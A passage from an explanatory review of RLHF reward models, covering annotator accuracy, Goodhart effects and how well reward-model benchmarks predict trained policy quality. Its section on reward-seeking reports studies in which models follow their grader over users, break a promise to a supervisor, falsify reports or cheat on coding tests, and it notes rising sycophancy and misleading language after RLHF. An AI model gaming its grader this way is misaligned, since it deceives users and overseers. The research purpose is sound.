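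Chandna and colleagues also complain that the paper never mentions these features. This is slightly too strong, since an appendix table lists the task-specific reward model's inputs without the passage. But the table also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, although the policy saw part of it, so readers could easily have taken the omission for shorthand. The paper doesn't mention that the passage was shortened.

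The critique doesn't invalidate the human measurements. Evaluators who could consult the full passage were less accurate on the trained policies' answers, whatever caused the policies to write them. But the experiment doesn't show that a typical pipeline produces an effect of this size, and the rerun suggests that when a reward model can check the facts, answering correctly may be the easier way to score well. The finding applies best to tasks where the reward model can't check the facts, such as judging a summary of research papers without reading them. The programming result is better supported, because most problem descriptions fitted within the limit, but its reward rule was designed to imitate a weak evaluator.

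### Why an old accuracy figure stops applying

An annotator's accuracy is an average over the kinds of answer they see. Suppose an annotator catches 80% of clumsy wrong answers and 30% of persuasive ones. If 90% of the starting policy's wrong answers are clumsy and the rest are persuasive, the annotator catches 75% of them. If half of the policy's wrong answers are persuasive after training, the annotator catches 55%, even though they judge each kind as well as before.

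A small bias can cause such a shift. The exact solution to the KL-penalised problem scales each answer's probability in proportion to e^(r/β). When β is 0.1, persuasive wrong answers that score just 0.22 higher than clumsy ones grow from 10% to 50% of the wrong answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap means that annotators prefer the persuasive answer only 55% of the time. A real training run may stop well short of the exact solution, but the calculation shows how optimisation can magnify a preference that would be hard to notice in the original labels.

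*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies similar reasoning to answers that agree with a user's false belief. It proves that training makes such answers more common when they are overrepresented among the starting policy's highest-scoring answers. Developers could check for this before training by sampling many answers to prompts with false premises and seeing whether the top-scoring ones agree with the premise more often than the rest. The paper also derives a remedy, which is the policy closest to the standard RLHF solution among those that don't increase sycophancy. Both the check and the remedy require developers to know which failing to look for.

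Collecting fresh labels during training keeps the reward model up to date with the policy's answers, but it doesn't show whether the annotators are still accurate. To check this, developers need to know the correct answers to some of the new comparisons, because annotators can agree on the same mistake.

Human approval of the final policy is a surrogate metric. It would meet Prentice's criterion only if a test for a difference in approval were also a valid test for a difference in correctness. It didn't meet the criterion in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where approval rose without a matching gain in correctness because people approved more wrong answers after training. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar divergence. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the evaluators' top rating, a 48% increase. On a marketplace benchmark, all four kinds of misleading language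 the paper tracks also became more common, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements).

### Training towards whatever the grader wants

Wen and colleagues' policies could have learned the weaknesses of one particular reward signal. A policy might also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and producing it. The grader is whatever scores the policy's output, such as a reward model or a set of automated tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this strategy reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking policy behaves as its developers intend whenever the grader rewards that behaviour.

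Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model follows its grader or its users by changing what it believes each prefers. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the first copy used its grader's preferred style 80% of the time and the second used that same style 40% of the time, the difference would suggest that the model follows the grader. The opposing preferences matter because, in early trials with a single party, models sometimes inferred that everyone else shared that party's preference.

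They applied this to four checkpoints from a single OpenAI o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They tested three style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. That took 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint, which they compared on 14 coding evaluations. On average, later checkpoints favored the grader more over each of the other three parties, while results for pairings without the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python problems but weaker and less certain on some other tasks, including longer programming exercises.

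Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
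| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. A second evaluation, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when the documents said the grader rewarded honesty, so a developer who tested only that condition would have seen an improvement. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives a simpler example without the invented documents. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model answered 4.

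Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points for OpenAI's original open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. They caution that the o3 trend comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and that the fine-tuning may have changed the models in other ways. In the early checkpoint, for instance, fine-tuning on either set of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps by making honesty more prominent.

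The study bears only indirectly on annotator accuracy, because it didn't involve human annotators and the graders its documents describe are automated. If a policy adapts to whoever it expects to judge it, hiring new annotators who didn't label the training data may not restore the accuracy that the old ones lost. In Wen and colleagues' study, the policy's wrong programs had already passed tests that students wrote after training ended, though those tests may simply have resembled the easy ones that the policy had learned to pass.

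## Ten reward models of graded accuracy and the policies they produced

Two reward models usually differ in several ways, such as base model, data and training method, which makes it hard to tell how much of the difference between their policies comes from accuracy. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen and colleagues built ten reward models that differed only in how many wrong labels they were trained on, optimised a policy against each, and checked whether the more accurate reward models produced better policies.

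They pooled about 112,000 comparisons from eight public datasets and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers, which makes length less useful to a reward model for predicting which answer was preferred. They then made ten copies of the data, flipped a different share of the labels in each, and fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model on each copy. The flips overlapped as much as possible, so copies with 5% and 15% of their labels flipped would disagree on 10% of labels.

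Each of the ten reward models served in turn as the gold reward, which judged the results in place of people, while the other nine served as proxies. This gives 90 combinations. A proxy's accuracy was the share of answer pairs in RewardBench that it ranked in the same order as the gold model.

The starting policy was also Llama 3 Instruct. For best-of-n sampling, Wen and colleagues drew 1,280 answers to each of 2,733 prompts, which required about 35 million scores across the ten reward models. For PPO, they set the KL penalty to zero.

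### The normalised drop ratio

Gold rewards from different models are on different scales, so Wen and colleagues measured policy quality as a ratio. If G is a policy's average gold reward,

normalised drop ratio = (G(trained on proxy) − G(start)) / (G(trained on gold) − G(start))

Suppose the starting policy averages 1.0, a policy trained directly on the gold reward reaches 3.0, and a policy trained on the proxy reaches 2.5. Training on the proxy raised the average by 1.5, compared with 2.0 for the gold reward, so the ratio is 0.75. A ratio of zero means that training on the proxy did not improve the policy, and a negative ratio means that it made the policy worse.

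The paper calls this ratio "regret", which is confusing because high regret is normally bad and a high ratio here is good. Strictly, regret is the shortfall from the best policy within a given KL divergence of the starting policy. Nobody can compute that best policy, so the paper uses one trained on the gold reward with the same settings instead. The positive relationship it reports between accuracy and regret therefore means that more accurate reward models preserved more of the gain.

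### Is the correlation weak?

| Accuracy against normalised drop ratio | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.63 | 0.52 |

Spearman's coefficient is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation computed on ranks instead of values. Kendall's is the share of pairs ordered the same way on both measures minus the share ordered in opposite ways. A Kendall value of 0.66 means that the result with the higher accuracy also had the higher ratio in about 83% of pairs, and 0.47 means about 73%. For the last row, Wen and colleagues took the most accurate proxy for each gold model, found where its policy ranked among the nine, and averaged the reciprocals of those ranks. Picking a proxy at random would score 0.31, and always picking the one with the best policy would score 1.

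The abstract calls the correlation "weak", which understates these figures. Most researchers would call a correlation of 0.75 strong and 0.61 at least moderate. Wen and colleagues' conference slides describe accuracy as "useful but limited", which is a better summary. They seem to have been impressed by how much policy quality varied among reward models of similar accuracy. In a straight-line fit, accuracy accounts for about 57% of the variation in the ratio under best-of-n and 41% under PPO.

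"Weak" is the more accurate word when a developer is choosing among good reward models. If the models' accuracies spanned only a third of the range, with the same scatter, the Pearson correlations would fall to about 0.35 and 0.27. An appendix experiment by Wen and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained reward models on one tenth of the data, two tenths and so on, and found a much lower correlation than among reward models built from Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They suggest that the models trained on different amounts of data were too similar in accuracy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that reward model accuracy in general often correlates poorly with results after RLHF.

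The estimates are also imprecise. If the 90 combinations were independent, the 95% interval for the PPO correlation of 0.61 would run from about 0.46 to 0.73. If there were effectively ten data points, one per reward model, it would run from just below zero to 0.90. The uncertainty lies somewhere between the two. When Wen and colleagues tested different KL penalties on the same reward models, the Spearman correlation at zero penalty was 0.48 instead of 0.61, a difference the paper doesn't explain. The correlation was 0.50 with a penalty of 0.01, 0.67 with 0.05 and 0.63 with 0.1. A moderate penalty may make PPO more predictable, but the gap between the two zero-penalty figures is nearly as large as the apparent benefit. The mean reciprocal rank meanwhile fell from 0.52 to 0.38, so the most accurate proxy became less likely to produce the best policy.

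The design probably makes accuracy look like a better predictor of policy quality than it is in practice. Flipping more labels at random does more of the same kind of damage to a reward model, so accuracy is almost a measure of how many labels were flipped. Reward models in practice also differ in their biases. One may score longer answers higher and another may reward flattery, and the two can be equally accurate while leading a policy in different directions. The main experiment lacks such differences because all ten reward models share a base model and a set of comparisons. The gold model also comes from the same family, so a proxy is more likely to share its preferences than a person's.

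The one check with outside reward models used best-of-32 sampling on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation prompts, and GPT-4o graded the answers. Public reward models with higher RewardBench accuracy tended to select better answers, again with a lot of scatter.

### Which comparisons to test on

Accuracy depends on the comparisons in the test, and Wen and colleagues varied these in several ways while keeping the same policies. The choice of prompts mattered more clearly for best-of-n, which treats every prompt separately. The ratio on mathematics prompts had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics, but only 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on the other categories. Accuracy on coding was also the best predictor of the ratio on coding prompts, with a correlation of 0.72. However, accuracy on easy chat prompts predicted the ratio on chat prompts less well than accuracy on any other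 category did, perhaps because most reward models get the easy comparisons right.

PPO didn't follow this pattern. Accuracy on mathematics had only a 0.15 correlation with the ratio on mathematics, while accuracy on safety prompts was the best predictor for every category except coding. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence one another in PPO, where each update changes the weights that produce every answer. A reward model's faults on safety prompts could then affect the policy's answers to geometry questions.

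They also had GPT-4o reword some of the test prompts or replace them with new ones from the same category, while the policies still answered the originals. The correlation changed little for best-of-n, but under PPO it fell steadily as the share of altered prompts grew. A public benchmark may therefore predict PPO results less well than a test built from the developer's own prompts.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues that a reward model's accuracy on other models' answers may be misleading, because training applies the reward model only to the policy's own answers. Wen and colleagues' evidence on this is mixed. With test answers written by Llama 3, the starting policy, the correlation was 0.65 for PPO, the highest of the sources they tried, but 0.64 for best-of-n, the lowest. The original RewardBench answers, which came from many models, gave 0.61 for PPO and 0.75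 for best-of-n. These results don't fully test the argument, because the starting policy's answers can be very different from those it writes late in training.

The quality of the test answers mattered more than their source. Wen and colleagues ranked answers by gold reward and built tests from different parts of the ranking. The most predictive tests for best-of-n paired a middling answer with a poor one, while those for PPO paired a good answer with a middling one. Their explanation is that PPO pushes the policy further, so it matters whether the proxy can still tell good answers from decent ones.

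Using five answers per prompt instead of two also helped slightly. When accuracy was measured over all ten possible pairs, its correlation with the ratio rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. The best of the alternative ranking measures reached 0.68 and 0.69 respectively. These gains are about the size of the variation between randomly drawn tests, and under best-of-n none of the measures matched the original RewardBench pairs. With a fixed number of answers to score, more answers per prompt generally worked better than more prompts. But an annotator needs more comparisons to rank five answers than two. When Wen and colleagues fixed the number of comparisons and simulated annotator mistakes, the benefit of extra answers shrank quickly for best-of-n and was not significant for PPO.

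Calibration error, the gap between predicted probability and actual frequency, barely predicted policy quality, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. Multiplying every score by ten would ruin a reward model's calibration, but best-of-n would still select the same answers. PPO without a KL penalty would probably change little too, since Adam, the standard optimiser, adjusts for the overall scale of the loss, as Gao and colleagues point out. In Shen and colleagues' experiment with flipped labels, calibration improved on one dataset as the labels got worse, which is another reason to doubt calibration as a measure of reward model quality.

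### What accuracy would mean if errors were pure noise

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens. The mildest is regressional Goodhart, in which the proxy is the goal plus noise. Wen and colleagues use this variant to work out how accuracy should relate to overoptimisation.

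Let r* be the gold reward, z an independent error, and r = r* + z the proxy. Suppose that both r* and z are normally distributed around zero, with variances σ_r² and σ². Among answers whose proxy score is c, the average gold reward is then d × c, where

d = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²)

So d is the share of the proxy gain that is real. The paper's appendix defines d as a policy's average gold reward divided by its average proxy reward, and derives the same expression.

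To connect d with accuracy, take two random answers. The reward model ranks them correctly if the gap between their proxy scores has the same sign as the gap between their gold scores. Both gaps are normally distributed, and the correlation between them is √d, the same as between the scores themselves. Two such quantities with correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, so

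accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d)/π

Wen and colleagues express accuracy as an integral that they describe as too complex to solve analytically, and they plot it numerically. This formula gives the integral's exact value.

The same assumptions predict a normalised drop ratio of √d for best-of-n, whatever the value of n. If the highest of n draws from a normal distribution lies m standard deviations above the mean on average, selecting by gold reward gains m × σ_r. Selecting by the proxy raises the proxy score by m × √(σ_r² + σ²), and a share d of that increase is a gain in gold reward. Dividing this gain by m × σ_r gives √d.

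| Accuracy | Share of proxy gain that is real (d) | Share of attainable gain kept (√d) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 65% | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 85% | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

A reward model with 75% accuracy thus overstates the improvement by a factor of two but still delivers 71% of the improvement a perfect one would. Going from 65% to 75% accuracy adds 26 percentage points to that share, while going from 85% to 90% adds only 6. Under these idealised assumptions, accuracy would meet Prentice's criterion for best-of-n, because any two reward models with the same accuracy would select equally good answers.

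The formula requires the test pairs to be random draws from the policy's own answers. Benchmarks often pair a good answer with a clearly bad one, which inflates accuracy. If gold reward and noise have equal variance, a reward model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, but it ranks 92% correctly when the two answers' gold rewards are two standard deviations apart. Putting 92% into the formula would give 94% as the share of the proxy gain that was real, when the true share is 50%.

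### Where the data leave the curve

Wen and colleagues estimated d for their best-of-n results and plotted it against accuracy. The points follow the general trend, with some outliers that the curve doesn't explain. Some of the mismatch could come from how they estimated d. They first normalised the reward scores, and if this gave both models' scores the same variance, the ratio of gold to proxy reward equals √d instead of d. At 75% accuracy, the ratio would then be 0.71 instead of 0.50 even if the noise model held perfectly.

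However, normalisation can't explain a falling gold reward. When the cleanest reward model served as gold, the gold score hardly dropped as n increased, whichever proxy was used for selection. When the reward model trained on 15% flipped labels served as gold, the gold score fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the first case. Independent normal noise can't produce such a fall, so there must be another cause.

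Accuracy stays the same when the gold model and the proxy swap roles, because it only measures how often the two models agree. The noise model therefore predicts that the policy will keep the same share of the gain either way. But Wen and colleagues found no obvious symmetry in the normalised drop ratios, which is even more direct evidence that accuracy alone does not determine how much of the gain is kept.

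Gao and colleagues explain such falls by saying that optimisation produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. This is a case of extremal Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant compare to a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's range. Their remaining two kinds of Goodhart effect are causal, where acting on the measure breaks its link to the goal, and adversarial, where somebody with other aims exploits the measure.

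Gao and colleagues use their formula for policy gradient training to estimate the effect of splitting a run into k equal stages and training a reward model on fresh labels for each stage. If the constants stay the same from stage to stage, this adds β × d × log k to the final gold reward, where d is the distance covered by the whole run, measured as the square root of the KL divergence. The gain comes entirely from the term they attribute to extremal Goodhart. Developers need a better reward model to reduce the loss from ordinary noise, which remains even when the reward model is retrained on fresh labels.

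The distribution of a reward model's errors also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed errors, such as normally distributed ones, with heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty can raise quality without limit. If errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the starting model. An extremely high score is then far more likely to come from one huge error than from an excellent answer. Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests but doesn't prove that the models' errors are too. They also say that errors don't seem to be independent of quality in practice.

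When errors are correlated with quality, a more accurate reward model can have a lower d. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) works out the case where gold reward and error are normally distributed, without assuming they are independent. Suppose the gold reward has variance 1 and the error has variance 0.5. If their covariance is 0.3, so that the reward model exaggerates how good the good answers are, accuracy is 85% and d is 0.62. If it is −0.3, accuracy falls to 76% but d rises to 0.78. The more accurate reward model overstates gains more, but it still gives better answers under best-of-n, keeping 90% of the attainable gain against 74%. A large gap between proxy and gold scores therefore isn't by itself a sign of a bad policy.

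### Low error on the training data is not enough

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that low error on the training data does not guarantee low regret. As in the example of the eleven-paragraph replies about eggs, a mistake on answers that rarely occur in the data adds almost nothing to the average error, but the policy can learn to produce those answers all the time.

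A bound from Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, shows how large this effect can be:

average error on the policy's answers ≤ C × √(mean squared error on the training answers)

C is 1 if the policy writes the same mix of answers as the reward model's training data, and it grows as the policy favours answers that were rare in that data. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the reward model scores every answer correctly except one in 10,000, which it scores 1 instead of 0. Its root mean squared error is 0.01, and it ranks at least 99.98% of random pairs correctly. For a policy that writes only the misjudged answers, C is 100, so the bound allows an average error of 1, which is exactly the policy's actual error.

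The harm from the flaw depends on how hard the developer optimises. Best-of-16 would encounter a misjudged answer on about 0.16% of prompts, and best-of-1,280 on 12%. Policy gradient training could produce only misjudged answers at a KL divergence of about 9.2, which is less than Gao and colleagues reached with best-of-60,000. Under the bound, a small enough training error keeps the policy's error small if C stays below a fixed limit. But C depends on the policy, which developers don't yet have when they test the reward model.

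More labels of the same kind may not solve this. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that if no setting of the reward model's weights matches human preferences exactly, training finds the best compromise for the starting policy's answers. That compromise is generally not the best one for the trained policy's answers, even with unlimited data. They therefore retrain the reward model at intervals on the same labels, giving more weight to comparisons between answers that the current policy has become more likely to write. On summarisation and chatbot tasks, this gave better policies than standard PPO or DPO. But it can only reweight comparisons that annotators have already made, so it offers little protection against kinds of answer missing from the data.

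## Reward model benchmarks tested against trained policies

Few developers build ten reward models and compare the results, as Wen and colleagues did. Most choose one from near the top of a public benchmark's leaderboard. These benchmarks are fixed sets of labelled comparisons on which anyone can score a reward model. The best known is RewardBench, which a team led by Nathan Lambert released in 2024. It has 2,985 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The reward models on a public leaderboard differ in base model, size, training data and method, so they are a harder test than Wen and colleagues' ten of whether a more accurate reward model gives a better policy.

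### Larger reward models, small gains

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found early signs that a reward model's benchmark score may not predict the quality of the policy trained with it. They trained four reward models with 13 or 70 billion parameters, using either UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a language model, or a mixture of six datasets that included UltraFeedback. They scored each reward model on RewardBench, used it to pick the best of 16 answers, and used it to train the same 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO.

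| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | Average after PPO | Maths score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | +7.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | +9.5 | 61.8 | 51.5 |

The policy averaged 56.8 across six categories of tests before PPO. Training with any of the four reward models raised this by 5 to 6 points, and the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the smallest gain. The best policy was trained with the larger UltraFeedback reward model and scored 0.6 points higher than the policy trained with the smaller one. A five-point improvement on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, accounts for about 0.4 of those 0.6 points, since GSM8K is one of two tests in the reasoning category.

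The reward models' best-of-16 gains differed by up to 4.5 points, but their PPO averages differed by only 1.2, partly because the two averages cover different tests. The best-of-16 average covers only tasks with long written answers, while the PPO average includes factual questions on which preference learning has almost no effect. The order under PPO could also be mostly chance, since there are only four reward models and their PPO averages are so close.

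The choice of preference data mattered far more. When Ivison and colleagues trained the same policy with DPO on 14 datasets, its average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The lowest average came from training on votes by Chatbot Arena users. These votes improved instruction following by 6.5 points but lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, apparently because the users tended to prefer more toxic replies. A policy trained with a reward model that predicted those votes perfectly would presumably have learned the same preference.

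### Checking a benchmark against users' votes

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), and tested whether it predicts the quality of trained policies. The first part of PPE is 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, in which 6,120 people compared answers from 20 leading models. The second part has 2,555 prompts from five tests with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, maths, science, programming and instruction following. Each of these prompts comes with 32 answers from a single language model, and a program marks each answer right or wrong.

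The same model wrote all 32 answers, so a reward model can't score well just by recognising which model wrote the better one. Frick and colleagues also removed most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct, since these are of little use for testing a reward model's judgement. The large sets of answers let them simulate best-of-n sampling for every n up to 32. Many reward models showed overoptimisation on the programming problems.

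To validate the benchmark, Frick and colleagues chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and every reward model scored the same answers. For each reward model, the highest-scoring answer to a prompt became the preferred one, and an answer from a randomly chosen position in the ranking became the rejected one. They then trained a copy of Llama with DPO on each of the nine sets of labels. They put the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, and users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

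The policies' Arena scores ranged from 1172 to 1216, which means users would prefer the best policy to the worst about 56% of the time. The untrained Llama scored 1178. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below it, within the margin of error, so training with those reward models produced no detectable improvement.

Accuracy on the human votes best predicted the Arena scores. Frick and colleagues give 0.77 as their benchmark's overall correlation with policy quality. Accuracy on the checkable answers was less predictive, with maths the most informative of the five subjects. How accurately a reward model ranked the 20 original models had almost no correlation with the quality of the policy trained with it.

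Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B is an example of that last result. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* reports that, on hard prompts, its ranking of the 20 models had a correlation of 0.95 with the users' ranking, but it agreed with only 56.6% of individual votes. The policy trained with it was among the weakest. Ranking models correctly only requires their average scores, over hundreds of answers, to be in the right order, whereas the DPO experiment used the reward model to choose between individual answers from a single model. LMArena therefore suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training, and rank correlation to choose a judge for comparing finished models.

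The same tables include a baseline that judges answers by their length. It agreed with 59.8% of the votes on hard prompts, a higher share than three of the nine reward models achieved. One of those three, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, nevertheless produced the fourth-best policy. Accuracy on votes partly measures whether a reward model favors longer answers, as voters do. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for style, the scores' correlations with vote accuracy fell slightly, while their correlations with accuracy on checkable answers didn't change.

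Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's weakest area may matter more than its average. They divided the votes into six categories, such as coding, maths and easy prompts, and put the accuracies for each on a common scale. The correlation with policy quality peaked at 0.80 when they used scores from near the bottom of each reward model's range of category scores. They suggest that a policy can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one domain during training.

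### How much nine policies can show

With nine policies, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. The 0.80 for the weakest categories is well inside this interval, so the experiment can't show that the weakest category predicts better than the average. The choice of metric is also uncertain, because Frick and colleagues chart 74 combinations of metric and prompt type. If 74 independent metrics had no true link to policy quality, the best would typically reach a correlation of about 0.75 by luck. PPE's metrics overlap heavily, so luck would contribute less, but the best-scoring metric still needs testing on new reward models.

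A single reward model can also change the result. In the published tables, average accuracy on checkable answers correlates with the Arena scores at about 0.60. Without Athene-RM-70B, the most accurate of the nine reward models, the correlation drops to about 0.33.

For the original RewardBench, the correlation with policy quality was negative. The researchers had picked the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, so they compared only a narrow range, and the result doesn't show that choosing by RewardBench is worse than choosing at random. It does suggest that the benchmark could no longer separate the leading models. This may be because developers had tuned their reward models to it. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and its successor, RewardBench 2, agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for ones they had trained themselves,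 which is consistent with such tuning.

PPE also had an advantage in this comparison because its votes, most of the training prompts and the final judges all came from Chatbot Arena. A developer whose users resemble the Arena's can expect PPE to be informative, but one building a medical assistant has less reason to. Ivison and colleagues saw safety drop after training on Arena votes, a result that would count as a success if the same voters were the judges.

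Frick and colleagues also acknowledge the limitation of training with DPO on a fixed set of answers. Each reward model scored only answers from the starting policy, whereas in PPO it would have scored new answers throughout training. The DPO experiment also used only the order of the scores, so it couldn't detect any effect of their spread. These features make the experiment resemble best-of-16 followed by imitation, where accuracy is most likely to predict the outcome. They also weaken the proposed explanation for the weakest-category result, since a policy has little chance to exploit a reward model that never scores its new answers.

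### Shortcuts in the test answers

A benchmark can fail to predict policy quality because its wrong answers are too easy to recognise. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, using 14 public reward models and maths problems, which have objectively correct answers. In RewardBench's maths section, people wrote the preferred solutions, which average 219 tokens. The rejected ones come from a version of GPT-4 without RLHF and tend to be much longer. A reward model can therefore score well by favouring solutions that are short or look human-written, but neither preference helps when all the answers it judges come from the same language model.

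Kim and colleagues first measured how badly each reward model's scores diverge from true quality. They used it to select the best of up to 1,024 answers and fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to both the reward model's scores and the share of selected answers that were correct. Their measure, the degree of overoptimisation, is

γ = area between the two curves / area under the true-quality curve

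If γ is zero, the scores track true quality exactly. It predicted results well for best-of-64 and also for PPO, where it explained more than 70% of the variation. But measuring it takes over 500,000 scored answers per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a cheaper test that would predict γ. They compared 16 designs, including these:

| Preferred solutions | Rejected solutions | Share of variation in γ explained |
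|---|---|---|
| Written by people (as in RewardBench) | One, from GPT-4 without RLHF | 3% |
| Human solutions rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 82% |
| Human solutions rewritten by GPT-4o | Three restyled versions of one GPT-4o answer | 21% |
| Human solutions rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from various models | 94% |
| Three, from various models | Three, from various models | 94% |

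The figures are for one of the two policies tested, with true quality measured by correct answers; the other policy showed a similar pattern. Rewriting the human solutions removed much of the difference in style, and drawing wrong answers from several models tested the reward models on more kinds of mistake. Restyling one wrong answer added little, since every version contained the same mistake. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, an earlier paper on the same benchmark problem, also found that results on a one-against-many test correlated strongly with those of optimised policies, while RewardBench results correlated only weakly.

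The benchmark design that best predicted γ explained about 90% of the variation in γ but 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another design explained more than 83% of the variation in PPO results. Kim and colleagues warn against building a benchmark to match γ as closely as possible, because γ comes from best-of-n sampling and PPO has its own sources of variation. With 14 reward models, the ranking of the leading designs is uncertain, but the gap between 3% and 94% is much too large to dismiss.

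### Seventeen reward models used for training

RewardBench 2 has several of the features that Kim and colleagues recommend. Most of its 1,865 prompts have one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the answers were written by 20 models and by people. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users, so developers are less likely to have trained on them. The benchmark is named *RewardEval* in the conference version of the paper.

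Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-16 results for 113 reward models. Tülu 3 8B SFT, a Llama 3.1 model with instruction tuning but no preference learning, wrote 16 answers to each prompt in seven standard tests, and each reward model picked one. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. The 95% interval would be about 0.82 to 0.91 if the reward models were independent, but many of them share base models and data. Scores on the factuality section had the highest correlation with the results, and those on the maths section were especially informative about maths and coding.

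This result may not extend to stronger policies. Malik and colleagues also tried generating the answers with three better models, but so many of the 16 answers were correct that it mattered little which one was chosen. They kept the weaker model because it showed clearer differences between the reward models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) criticizes RewardBench 2 and similar benchmarks more broadly because their predictions are checked against indirect measures of policy quality, such as general question-answering tests.

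Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. It started with an average of 54.1 over nine tests. Their published scores allow the correlation between RewardBench 2 and the PPO results to be worked out for different groups:

| Reward models included | Number | Correlation with PPO result |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.72 |
| All except three very weak ones | 14 | −0.72 |
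| Those whose base model and prompts match the policy's | 12 | 0.88 |
| Matching ones, without the three very weak ones | 9 | −0.26 |

The researchers deliberately trained some of the three very weak reward models on reversed preferences. The three scored 41.4, 22.1 and 6.1 on RewardBench 2, and their policies averaged 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0. The benchmark is therefore useful for rejecting bad reward models, but it doesn't help identify the best of the remaining 14. Among those, the reward model with the highest benchmark score produced the worst policy.

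The nine strong, matching reward models scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2, but their policies all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest RewardBench 2 score, 55.5. That model also scored lowest of the nine on the original RewardBench and on RM-Bench, another accuracy test. The policy trained with the lowest scorer on RewardBench 2 averaged 60.2, and the one trained with the highest scorer averaged 59.8.

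These differences are too small to show that less accurate reward models trained better policies. Two of the nine reward models have the same base model, data, learning rate and number of passes through the data, yet their policies differ by 0.8 points, two thirds of the range across all nine, so the nine policies are best treated as tied. PPE did no better than RewardBench 2 at separating them. Accuracy on PPE's human votes, the best predictor in the DPO experiment, had a correlation of only about 0.12 with the PPO results.

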